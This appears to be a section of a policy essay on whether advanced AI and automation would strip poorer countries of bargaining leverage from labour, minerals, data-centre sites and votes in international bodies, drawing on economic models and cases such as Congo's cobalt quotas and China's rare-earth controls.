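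The analogy is weaker in other ways. Rich states never relied on taxes from poor countries' workers or paid for most of those countries' schools, so they have less to withdraw. The Honduran government would still depend on Honduran taxpayers and have a selfish reason to educate them, unless it too found income that didn't come from their work.

### What full automation does to wages and catch-up

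How much leverage workers would lose depends on whether machines replace them or make them more productive. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) examines the extreme case, in which machines can do all work. It defines capital as everything productive apart from labour, from scissors to factories. Owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 per cent of income in developed countries, and workers most of the rest. Trammell and Patel think capital's share has stayed within limits because capital needs workers to use it. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less and an hour of the carpenter's time becomes more valuable. Once robots can swing the hammers, more capital no longer makes workers scarcer, and capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

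This would also end the main way poor countries catch up, which is by giving their many workers better equipment and methods that quickly raise their output. Trammell and Patel argue that if output no longer depended on workers, countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. A country that started with a fiftieth of America's capital per person would remain at about a fiftieth of America's income per person. Its income could still grow as fast as America's, but people who owned no capital and lived on wages could become much poorer.

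With full automation, a shortage of engineers would no longer keep investors away, because robot factories could operate almost anywhere. But the host government would have little hold over the investors. Suppose a company has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its taxes, the company puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, but in less than a year at a 100 per cent return, which is conceivable if robots build robots.

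Trammell and Patel add that people can have power because production needs them or because they can do damage. Automation removes only the first kind of power. In 2016, for example, the European Union promised Turkey up to €6 billion in a deal under which Turkey hosted Syrian refugees and limited crossings to Greece. Turkey had leverage because it could let refugees cross, whether or not European employers wanted to hire them.

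### Robots and the direction of investment

Poorer countries could fall further behind long before full automation, even if no one cheats or threatens them. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a 2020 International Monetary Fund working paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues, models a rich region with 15 times the income per person of a poor one. In the basic version, the regions differ only in how productively they use what they have. Both produce with labour, ordinary capital and "robots", which stand for AI and automation generally.

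The result depends on how easily firms can replace workers with robots, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the model, the ratio of robots per worker in the two regions equals the ratio of their wages raised to the power σ. If wages are ten times higher in the rich region, it has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. Because the rich region has far more robots, it gains far more when robots improve.

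Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots. When σ is 1, both regions gain equally. When σ is 3, income per person in the rich region eventually rises by 39 per cent. The poor region gains less in the long run, and its output falls for a time because its savers invest in the rich region, where workers are expensive and investment in robots to replace them earns more. Wages fall at first in both regions, but further and for longer in the poor one. Its savers later receive interest from abroad, which eventually lets the region consume more than it produces, though the workers who lost wages may get little of this. Closing the border to capital would prevent most of the initial fall, but the region would lose that later income.

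In another version, robots replace only unskilled workers, and the poor region specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour. Better robots make those goods cheaper. If σ is high, the fall in price outweighs the benefit of the robots and leaves the poor region permanently poorer than before.

The evidence that σ is above 1 is suggestive at best. Across 43 countries in 2010, manufacturing wages that were 1 per cent higher went with about 1.65 per cent more robots per worker. A doubling of robot productivity is also a very small change compared with superintelligence, and the model doesn't allow workers to move between regions. Alonso and colleagues note that the gap might widen less if unskilled workers could migrate to rich countries. However, when they distinguish skilled from unskilled workers within a single industry, better robots cut unskilled wages more in the rich region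 than in the poor one. Employers in rich countries would then have less reason to lobby for visas at the time when poor countries most wanted them.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how the world can get richer while a country that sells labour gets poorer. In their simplest model, output per worker is k^α, where k is capital per worker and α is capital's share of income. Workers get the remaining share, 1 − α. Automation raises α, which pushes wages up by increasing total output and down by reducing labour's share of it.

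Suppose k is 4 and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker rises from 1.74 to 2, or 15 per cent, while the wage falls from 1.04 to 1. If k is 16, the same change raises the wage from 1.82 to 2, because labour is so scarce relative to capital that the growth in output outweighs the fall in labour's share. Over time, owners who earn more from capital will probably accumulate more of it, which pushes wages back up. Korinek and Stiglitz show that wages may still stay lower if something else that production needs, such as land, is so scarce that its owners receive the gains.

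Within one country, a government could tax those who gain from automation and compensate those who lose, but when a Bangladeshi tailor loses income to a machine in Ohio, no government has authority over both the tailor and the machine's owner. Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that workers in rich countries used their economic importance to win political power and legal protection during what they call the Age of Labor. Most developing countries haven't been through such a period, so their workers could lose their economic importance before they have won much power or protection.

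### The record since the 1990s

Dev Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021) found in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* that poorer countries had been slowly catching up with rich ones since the mid-1990s, mainly because their own growth had sped up rather than because rich countries had slowed down. The 2020s have been worse. Newswav's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a ’lost decade’* reports a forecast that developing economies other than China and India will not regain their pre-pandemic income relative to rich countries until after 2028.

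Industrial robots spread during the same period without stopping the catch-up. Middle-income countries had about 5 per cent of the world's robots in 2010 and almost 24 per cent in 2016, largely because of China. This is some evidence against the view that any automation hurts poor countries. It isn't evidence against Trammell and Patel's argument, because they attribute the catch-up to poor countries having valuable labour that they were using badly. To the extent that this explains the past thirty years, those countries stand to lose if labour stops being valuable.

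### Comparative advantage and the price of an hour

Even a country that is worse than others at producing everything gains from trade if it concentrates on what it is least bad at. This is economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to trade. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 reports or sew 100 shirts, and a person can write one report or sew one shirt. Each shirt the machine sews means ten fewer reports, while each shirt the person sews means only one fewer. The person should therefore sew shirts and trade them for reports, and both sides gain at any rate between one and ten reports per shirt.

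This reply is correct, but it is less reassuring than it seems. If an hour of machine time costs $1 and owners can add as many machines as they like, a machine-made shirt costs one cent in machine time. A person who sews one shirt an hour will then earn at most a cent an hour. That cent buys ten reports, so the person is better off than without any trade, and may be better off than today in everything that machines make cheaply. The same may not be true of food if land keeps it expensive. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a densely populated country that exports manufactured goods to pay for imported food, where cheaper machines could push wages below what workers need to survive.

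Comparative advantage guarantees that a country does better with trade than without it, but trade with machine owners may still be worse for the country than it was before they had the machines. Comparative advantage does not preserve leverage either. If the workers in this example went on strike, the buyer would lose at most a cent for each missing shirt.

The price wouldn't fall so far if a shortage of chips or electricity kept machines scarce. Their owners might then use them all for more valuable work than sewing. People would keep the sewing jobs, and their wages would depend on the value of the machines' work. This comparative advantage would give poorer countries some leverage, but only until their customers could build enough machines.

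### Work that people want from people

Some services may stay scarce however capable machines become, because customers want a person to provide them. People might still prefer human nurses, nannies or priests. Trammell and Patel accept that if labour remained a bottleneck for some important goods and services, its share of income could even rise, as other things became cheap and spending shifted towards those that were still scarce.

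If a rich economy grew a hundredfold and spent a thousandth of its income on services from people in poorer countries, that spending would equal a tenth of its present income. This is about thirty times the share of income that rich countries now give in aid.

Poorer countries might still have little say over the terms. Most such services require the worker to be in the same place as the customer, so the rich state would decide whom to admit. The Philippines, India and Ghana could all send nurses, and unless they acted together, each would have to accept roughly what the others accepted. Tourism gives poorer countries somewhat more leverage, because the customer has to come to them and sites such as Machu Picchu cannot be moved. People who prefer human workers might also turn out to prefer their own compatriots, particularly if many of those compatriots had just lost their jobs.

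### Countries with little labour leverage to lose

Many of the poorest countries sell hardly any labour to the rich world. According to the World Bank, nearly 90 per cent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. Most of these businesses are in farming, shops and hospitality. A strike by Malawi's market traders would badly hurt Malawians but have almost no effect on American companies.

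If premise 2 is true, Bangladesh, Vietnam and the Philippines therefore have much more leverage to lose than Malawi or Chad. The poorest countries would mostly lose the chance to gain leverage, since cheap machines could close off the export-led growth that turned South Korea from a poor country into one whose products others need.

The losses may already have begun in office work. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. But the World Bank also cites studies that found no measurable effect on outsourcing, and others that found outsourcing increased because AI made workers abroad more productive.

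### AI as a substitute for missing experts

The World Bank is much more hopeful than the models of automation. It argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, because AI supplies the expertise they most lack. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori that works by text message on basic phones gave pupils nearly a year's worth of extra learning in eight months, for about $5 each. Such tools improve a country's alternatives to a deal with rich countries, even if they don't make rich countries need it more.

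This optimism concerns AI far short of superintelligence. The World Bank treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, which changes what workers do but still requires workers. In its advanced scenario, 75 per cent of occupations are exposed to AI by 2035, including jobs in which AI would help the worker. In its moderate scenario, which it considers more likely, only 25 per cent of employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed by then.

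Even at these levels, the World Bank sees a high probability that AI will increase inequality between countries. In the most optimistic estimate it cites for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3.

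Labour's leverage also depends on the type of work. Generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones, because more people in poorer countries work with their hands. A superintelligence without good robots could design a power station quickly but would still need thousands of people to build it. Until robots improved, manual workers might be worth more to the superintelligence's owners than they are to anyone today, and countries with many of them could ask for better terms. This leverage might not last, because the owners would have a strong incentive to use the superintelligence to develop better robots.

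## Minerals, energy and land as sources of leverage

Robots that replaced tailors in Bangladesh would still need land, electricity and copper for their motors. An economy that grew many times over would need far more of all three, so premise 2 could be true of labour but false of natural resources.

Copper shows how much buyers might be willing to pay. By a common industry estimate, a data centre contains about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so a one-gigawatt centre needs 27,000 tonnes. At $12,000 a tonne, that copper costs about $320 million, less than 1 per cent of the almost $40 billion cost of the whole centre. Even if the copper price tripled, the centre would probably still be built. The Democratic Republic of Congo, the second-largest copper producer, exported a record 1.72 million tonnes in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *Congo copper exports hit record levels* (2026).

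### Income without leverage

High export earnings don't necessarily bring leverage. Suppose a country supplies one tonne of a mineral to a buyer whose cheapest substitute costs 50 a tonne, so the country can charge at most 50. Superintelligence then produces a substitute that costs 20 a tonne, while the buyer's economy grows and its demand rises to five tonnes. The country can now charge only 20 a tonne, but it sells five, so its revenue doubles from 50 to 100. If it withholds a tonne, however, the buyer now has to spend only 20 on the substitute instead of 50.

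The country could still make the buyer spend 100 by withholding all five tonnes. But if the buyer was already paying 20 a tonne, the country would lose 100 in revenue, and the buyer would be no worse off once it had enough of the substitute. Wagner's argument implies that a seller that wants a political concession as well as money has to charge less than the substitute costs. At a price of 15, the country could once have asked for a concession worth 35 a tonne to the buyer, but now it could ask for only 5 a tonne, or 25 in all. A cut-off can do much more damage than this before the buyer has enough of the substitute, so leverage depends heavily on how long the switch takes.

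### The oil embargo of 1973

On 17 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers agreed to cut output by at least 5 per cent a month until Israel left the territories it had occupied in 1967. Within days they also began cutting off sales to the United States, and soon to the Netherlands. Oil companies got round this embargo by sending both countries oil from elsewhere, but nobody could get round the production cuts, which by December had removed roughly 9 per cent of the non-communist world's supply. The price rose from about $3 a barrel to almost $12.

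The political results were modest. Japan and the European Community issued statements closer to the Arab position, and Washington hurried to arrange limited Israeli pullbacks. But the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, while Israel still held most of the occupied land. The producers had become much richer, and so had Iran, which had not joined the embargo.

High prices then eroded the oil exporters' leverage. France built dozens of nuclear reactors, American power stations burned less oil, and companies developed fields in Alaska and the North Sea. Rich importers founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed to hold emergency stocks. OPEC, the exporters' cartel, produced about half of the world's oil in 1973 but under 30 per cent in 1985, and the price collapsed the following year. The exporters had a decade of high income before the collapse, because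 power stations and oilfields take years to build.

### Indonesia's nickel ore ban

Indonesia used its nickel to attract factories rather than to change other countries' foreign policy. It banned exports of unprocessed nickel ore in January 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in full in January 2020. Anyone who wanted Indonesian ore then had to process it in Indonesia, and Chinese companies built smelters there on a huge scale. According to government figures, nickel exports grew from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. Indonesia now mines about 67 per cent of the world's nickel, according to Skillings, a mining publication.

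The European Union challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and won in November 2022. The ruling has had no effect because Indonesia appealed to a body that had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019. China was the customer that could have punished Indonesia most, but it had little reason to because its companies were making money from the smelters.

But Indonesia's leverage is weaker than its market share suggests. The research group C4ADS estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies controlled about three-quarters of the country's refining capacity. World nickel production has also exceeded demand every year since 2022, according to USGS's *Nickel* (2026). The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) reports that the shift to iron-phosphate batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt, has slowed investment in Indonesian battery materials.

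Indonesia also sells many other goods to the United States, and Washington can threaten to put tariffs on them. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to remove restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States, as part of a deal that set the American tariff on its goods at 19 per cent instead of the threatened 32. Indonesian officials later said the commitment did not cover raw ore.

### Congo's cobalt suspension and quotas

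Congo is one of the world's poorest countries, and in 2024 it mined 77 per cent of the world's cobalt. Prices had fallen to historic lows by early 2025, reducing the government's revenue. On 22 February 2025 Congo's regulator suspended all cobalt exports. It extended the suspension twice and replaced it on 16 October with quotas. These allowed 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025 and 96,600 tonnes in each of the next two years, according to IEA's *DRC ARECOMS Decision No. 004/2025*. The annual quota is less than half of what Congo's mines produce. The price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main cobalt export, rose from $5.90 a pound to $25.25 over the year.

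Congo could wait because its cobalt comes mostly as a by-product of copper. Mining companies kept digging, sold the copper and stored the cobalt.

Buyers still adapted quickly. The Cobalt Institute calculates that Indonesia produced about 42,500 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, slightly more than Congo exported before the ban. SMM's *Expectations vs Fundamentals* (2026), an analysis from a Shanghai metals data company, reports that recycling's share of cobalt raw material production grew from about 13 per cent in early 2025 to 34 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Demand was also weak. *Battery metals recovery runs into stop-start EV market* (2026) reports that electric vehicle sales in China fell by 15 per cent in the first five months of 2026.

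MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the cobalt price had almost halved from its April peak, and Congo announced a second suspension of exports. Congo exported 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same period of 2024. At four times the old price, the smaller amount would bring in about 70 per cent more than the larger one did, but at twice the old price it would bring in about 15 per cent less. Congo still has the unsold cobalt, but releasing much of it will lower the price further.

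The restrictions have done more for Congo's income than for its political influence. China refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt, and mines with Chinese majority owners produce 72 per cent of Congo's. The United States needs very little cobalt. In *Cobalt*, an overview for the US Geological Survey, Ewing (2026) values all the cobalt the country used in 2025 at $320 million. At that year's prices, five years' supply would cost $1.6 billion, much less than the $10 billion the US Export-Import Bank is lending to support a new mineral stockpile.

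Congo got political help by offering access to its minerals. In 2025 the United States brokered a peace deal between Congo and Rwanda, which backs the M23 rebels in eastern Congo. A partnership signed that December gives American investors the first chance to bid for certain mining projects, according to AP's *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). Washington later imposed sanctions on Rwanda's army, though the fighting has continued. The United States had an incentive to help because it wanted to loosen China's hold on Congolese mining. If one country won the AI race outright, Congo would lose the benefit of the rivalry between the United States and China.

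### China's rare earth controls

Rare earths bring in little money but give China great leverage. The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, by official American figures, but carmakers and arms manufacturers can't do without the magnets that contain them. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

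On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked rare-earth magnets. By early July the United States had lifted its restrictions on selling chip-design software to China, under an agreement in which China would approve licences faster.

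In October China announced much broader controls, which also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. It suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. In return, the United States halved a 20 per cent tariff and suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries. China has since extended its suspension, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licences introduced in April 2025 remain compulsory.

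China got more from Washington in seven months than the Arab producers did, largely because buyers had no other refineries and building them takes years. The United States has taken a $400 million stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Japan, which suffered a similar cut-off in 2010, took more than a decade to reduce China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. China could also survive American retaliation in the meantime.

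Few poorer states have either advantage. Much of the ore for China's heavy rare earths comes from northern Myanmar, where a rebel group, the Kachin Independence Army, captured the main mining area in 2024. In 2025, China reportedly threatened to stop buying the ore unless the rebels stopped trying to take the town of Bhamo. China had the leverage because the rebels had almost nowhere else to send the ore for refining.

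### What superintelligence would change

Superintelligence would probably let buyers replace a mineral sooner. Substitutes already exist for most uses of cobalt, but many cost more or perform worse, and better materials science could remove those drawbacks. New sources could also open up. Ewing puts the cobalt in nodules on the sea floor at 5 billion tonnes, compared with 12 million tonnes in the world's reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably today. Robots that could collect the nodules cheaply would end Congo's dominance.

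Superintelligence would not speed everything up equally. New mines have taken about 16 years on average from discovery to production, and much of that time goes on permits, finance and construction. Copper is an element, so it has to be mined or recycled, and aluminium, the usual replacement in cables, conducts about 60 per cent as well for the same thickness. Resource leverage might therefore be greatest while the states controlling superintelligence were still building their robots and power stations, and fall once they had reliable substitutes and large stocks of scrap.

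AI could also help countries that sell minerals. Congo banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates in June 2026 to force companies to process more at home, according to Reuters' *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026). A shortage of engineers makes local processing hard, and cheap expert advice from an AI would make it easier. But a country whose refineries, hospitals and tax office all ran on American AI would take a great risk by withholding minerals from the United States.

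Mineral exporters may also depend on one another's exports. When conflict between the United States and Iran disrupted trade through the Gulf in 2026, Indonesia's cobalt and nickel refiners ran short of sulphur, three-quarters of which comes from the Middle East. The IEA reports that the conflict also disrupted helium production in Qatar, which affected chipmaking. A minor input can thus matter a good deal to the AI industry, at least until manufacturers find another source.

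### Sites and power for data centres

Electricity is hard to ship overseas, but a company can build its data centre beside the power station and send the results anywhere. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht proposes that countries without frontier AI offer American developers sites, electricity, money and political tolerance in exchange for guaranteed access to the models. Developers are short of computing power, and Americans increasingly object to having data centres near their homes.

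The best-known deal of this kind is between the United Arab Emirates and the United States, which announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The reported terms allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Chatham House regards the UAE as a valued partner that bargained from strength but still depends on American technology and on Washington's priorities not changing.

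Such a deal seems easier for the United States to break than Leicht suggests. Leicht argues that the United States would lose computing power it had already paid for, but Washington could cut off Emirati users and leave American customers connected to the same building. The host could respond by turning off the electricity, but it would lose its income and probably its supply of new chips. The directive of June 2026 made no exception for countries that hosted American data centres.

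In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon observed that a mining company loses much of its bargaining power once it has invested, because it can't take the mine away. A country that hosts a data centre gains some power over the investor in the same way. However, companies replace AI chips every few years, so an investor that disliked the host's new demands could stop sending replacements.

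Most poorer states would struggle to copy the UAE. A one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly twice the output of all Malawi's power stations. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal power and might eventually reach a gigawatt. Kenya's peak demand is a little over two gigawatts. Ethiopia's new dam on the Blue Nile can generate up to about 5 gigawatts, as much as the Abu Dhabi campus would need, but almost half of Ethiopians have no electricity. Paraguay is better placed because it is entitled to half the output of the 14-gigawatt Itaipú dam and has long sold much of its share to Brazil.

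None of these countries could also finance data centres in Ohio. They would offer little except power and land, which many others can supply. Lokshin found that the cost of computing differs little between countries, so a developer would lose little by going elsewhere. Paraguay might get good terms if only three countries were suitable hosts, but probably not if there were thirty.

### Whether a stronger state would pay

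All these bargains depend on the buyer being unable to take what it wants by force. Suppose that the country in the first example earns 100 a year from its mineral and that seizing and holding the mines would cost the buyer 150 a year. The buyer will then pay for the mineral. If autonomous weapons and mining robots reduced the cost of occupation to 30, a ruthless buyer would have no reason to pay more than 30. The seller would probably accept that price because it would otherwise lose the mines, and its income would fall by 70 per cent without an invasion.

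Governments have considered seizing resources before. In December 1973 British intelligence officials judged that the United States might occupy oilfields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi if the Arab oil embargo continued, and might have to stay for ten years. *Oil Fields as Military Objectives*, a study prepared for the US Congress in 1975, stressed that success would depend largely on capturing the installations intact and protecting them from sabotage. Superintelligence could make both tasks much easier. Troops and engineers would not have to spend ten years in a hostile country if machines could guard and repair the pipelines.

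In a more recent case, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and Trump announced days later that Washington would control the proceeds from selling 30 to 50 million barrels of Venezuelan oil. Trump also urged American oil companies to invest there, but the head of ExxonMobil called the country uninvestable. Force gave Washington control over oil that was ready for sale, but it didn't persuade companies to spend billions on new wells under laws that might change again. A government that could use its own robots to drill the wells would have less need to persuade them.

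A very rich buyer might still prefer to pay. If its economy had grown a hundredfold, 100 would be a trivial sum, and by going to war it could lose allies or provoke the other producer state into arming the victim. These restraints depend on voters, rivals and a habit of respecting borders rather than on anything the poorer state could withhold, so that state would have less control over its own affairs even if nobody attacked it.

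### Who receives the money

Income from resources often does little for a country's people. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since 1980 oil-producing developing countries had been 50 per cent more likely than others to have authoritarian governments and more than twice as likely to have civil wars. A government funded by oil needs few taxpayers, which is the pattern behind the intelligence curse. Control of the oil is also worth fighting over. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over long periods, found in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them less democratic. The link between resources and authoritarian government may instead arise because countries with weak governments develop few industries besides mining.

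Congo's cobalt quotas show how little of the revenue can reach the population even when a policy raises prices. Exporters pay a 10 per cent royalty. At the end-2025 price, the royalty on the basic annual quota of 87,000 tonnes comes to about $480 million, or less than $5 per person. The state also collects other taxes and owns shares in some mines, but foreign companies keep much of the rest.

The quotas also excluded most companies that had exported less than 100 tonnes in 2024. As a result, people who dig cobalt by hand lost many of their usual buyers, according to the Cobalt Institute, and their legal sales now depend on a state company with a quota of 470 tonnes a month. Congo's governments have a poor record with state companies. The Africa Progress Panel, a group led by Kofi Annan, calculated in 2013 that the country had lost $1.36 billion, about twice its annual spending on health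 and education, by selling stakes in five mining ventures too cheaply between 2010 and 2012.

Botswana, one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, did far better. It used its diamonds to pay for roads, schools and clinics while holding regular elections. But diamonds still provide about 80 per cent of its exports and a third of government revenue. Laboratory-grown diamonds now sell for a fraction of the price of mined ones, and buyers can't tell them apart without special equipment. Botswana's economy shrank by 3 per cent in 2024 as demand for mined diamonds fell.

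## Votes, treaties and the power to withhold consent

A country with no minerals and few workers still has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion, and poorer states hold most of the 193 votes. Laboratories can make a substitute for Botswana's diamonds but not for its vote, because only a recognised state can cast one. Votes could therefore give poorer states leverage even after their labour and minerals lost value, but only if the states controlling superintelligence still wanted other countries' approval.

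### One state, one vote

Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that governments can ignore. Poorer states have more formal power at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member present formally objects. Malawi, for example, could in principle block a world trade agreement on its own.

Developing countries made good use of this position in 2001, during the AIDS epidemic. WTO rules required members to protect patents for 20 years, which helped keep AIDS drugs too expensive for most African patients. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes how African governments, joined by Brazil, India and others, brought the problem to the WTO. Rich countries wanted a new round of trade talks, which could not start without poorer countries' agreement. In Doha, all members declared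 that governments could license companies to make patented medicines without the patent owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import such medicines, but the procedure was so cumbersome that by 2025 only Rwanda had used it, for one order of AIDS drugs from Canada.

A veto gives a state little power if the other side can make a deal without it. Countries adopted the WTO's patent rules by consensus, even though many developing countries disliked them. The United States and the European Community planned to leave the old trade agreement and join the new WTO, so any country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets, as the legal scholar Richard Steinberg explained in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002). Strong states can also use the veto themselves. Since 2017 the United States has blocked the appointment of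 new WTO appeal judges, which is why Indonesia could keep its nickel ore ban after losing its case.

### The price of a Security Council vote

The UN Security Council can authorise sanctions and wars. Five of its members are permanent and can each veto a resolution, while the other ten serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, which gives an elected member very little formal voting power. If members declared their support in random order, an elected member would cast the deciding vote less than 0.2 per cent of the time, because all five permanent members and exactly three others would already have to be in favour.

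The United States appears to pay for these votes anyway. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the American aid each developing country received during its years on the Council with what it received in other years between 1946 and 2001. After allowing for worldwide changes and regional trends, they found that aid was 59 per cent higher during a term, an increase of about $16 million a year for the average country.

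Council members might have received more aid because they were becoming more important anyway, or because a seat drew attention to their needs, rather than because donors were buying votes. To test this, Kuziemko and Werker sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members got essentially no extra aid in the quietest third of years, but nearly 170 per cent more, or about $45 million, in the busiest third. Countries start campaigning for seats years ahead, so they could hardly have chosen to serve during a crisis. Aid also did not rise in the year before a country's election, and it fell back soon after the term ended.

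These estimates are imprecise. The 59 per cent figure narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. When Kuziemko and Werker allowed for national income, which meant losing over a quarter of their data, the increase in the busiest years fell to about 110 per cent. They also could not show that aid changed votes, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without it. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which uses records of actual votes from 1960 to 2015, reports that American allies received more direct aid when they voted with the United States, while less friendly countries that did so received loans from the International Monetary Fund.

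The United States can usually act without a UN Security Council resolution, as it did when it invaded Iraq in 2003, so when it pays for votes it is probably buying legitimacy, the belief of other governments and the public that an action is rightful. That would explain why the price of a vote rises when an issue draws international attention. Competition among the elected members keeps the price low, because any four of their votes are enough if the permanent members agree. A state that refuses can also lose aid, as Yemen lost American aid after it voted against authorising force before the 1991 Gulf War.

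The extra money doesn't necessarily help the population. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found in 2010 that countries elected to the Council then grew more slowly and became less democratic than similar countries without a seat.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its extension

Poorer states have sometimes won more by withholding consent to a treaty. NTI's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* calls the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, a "grand bargain". Five states may keep nuclear weapons but must pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire them, accept inspections, and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear powers needed other states' consent because the treaty can't work if the countries capable of building a bomb stay out. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have built nuclear weapons.

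Several non-nuclear states, including Italy, refused to make this promise permanently. The treaty therefore ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. That gave non-nuclear states a second chance to bargain in 1995.

Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka presided over the 1995 conference on extending the NPT. His account, UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023), describes how the Western nuclear states and Russia lobbied almost every member government to make the treaty permanent. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, failed to agree on a common position, and the nuclear states soon had their majority. They still wanted to avoid a vote, because a public split would have weakened a treaty that any member can leave. This let South Africa and Indonesia ask for something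 in return.

*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) lists what states without nuclear weapons got in return for extending the treaty. Members would hold stricter reviews every five years, finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by September 1996, and negotiate a treaty on the material used in bombs. The nuclear states also promised systematic efforts to reduce their arsenals. According to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution*, Arab states say they accepted the extension because of a separate resolution backing a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

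Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. There is no treaty on bomb material and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by about two-thirds since 1995, though mainly because the United States and Russia had their own reasons to scrap old weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft conclusions. Other members kept wording supporting the test ban, despite American attempts to delete it. The draft then failed because of a dispute over Iran, and the review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row.

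The non-nuclear states traded a permanent, legally binding concession for promises that were only politically binding. Indonesia had proposed extending the treaty for 25 years at a time, which would have given them another chance to bargain in 2020. They can still leave the treaty, but a threat to leave is weak coming from a country like Malawi, which cannot build a bomb.

### Mining the deep seabed

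In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that minerals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, should belong to all humanity. Developing countries had enough votes to write much of this into the Law of the Sea Convention, which a UN conference adopted in 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The convention created an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted to mine had to survey enough seabed for two mines and leave half for the Enterprise or developing countries. If the Enterprise couldn't buy the necessary technology on the open market, the company had to sell it on fair commercial terms. Limits on production protected countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo).

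Rich countries wanted a convention because their navies needed to pass freely through straits and their mining companies needed legal titles that banks would accept. But President Reagan refused to sign it, and the United States got much of this in other ways. It treated the navigation rules as customary law that bound all countries even without the convention, and it agreed with several allies to respect one another's mining claims. Metal prices also fell, so nobody was in a hurry to mine.

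By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, and few of them could mine the seabed or pay for the International Seabed Authority. In 1994 they accepted a new agreement that removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, so the Enterprise, the Authority's mining arm, would have to buy technology on the open market or form joint ventures. The agreement also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, but it never has. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, without the Authority's approval.

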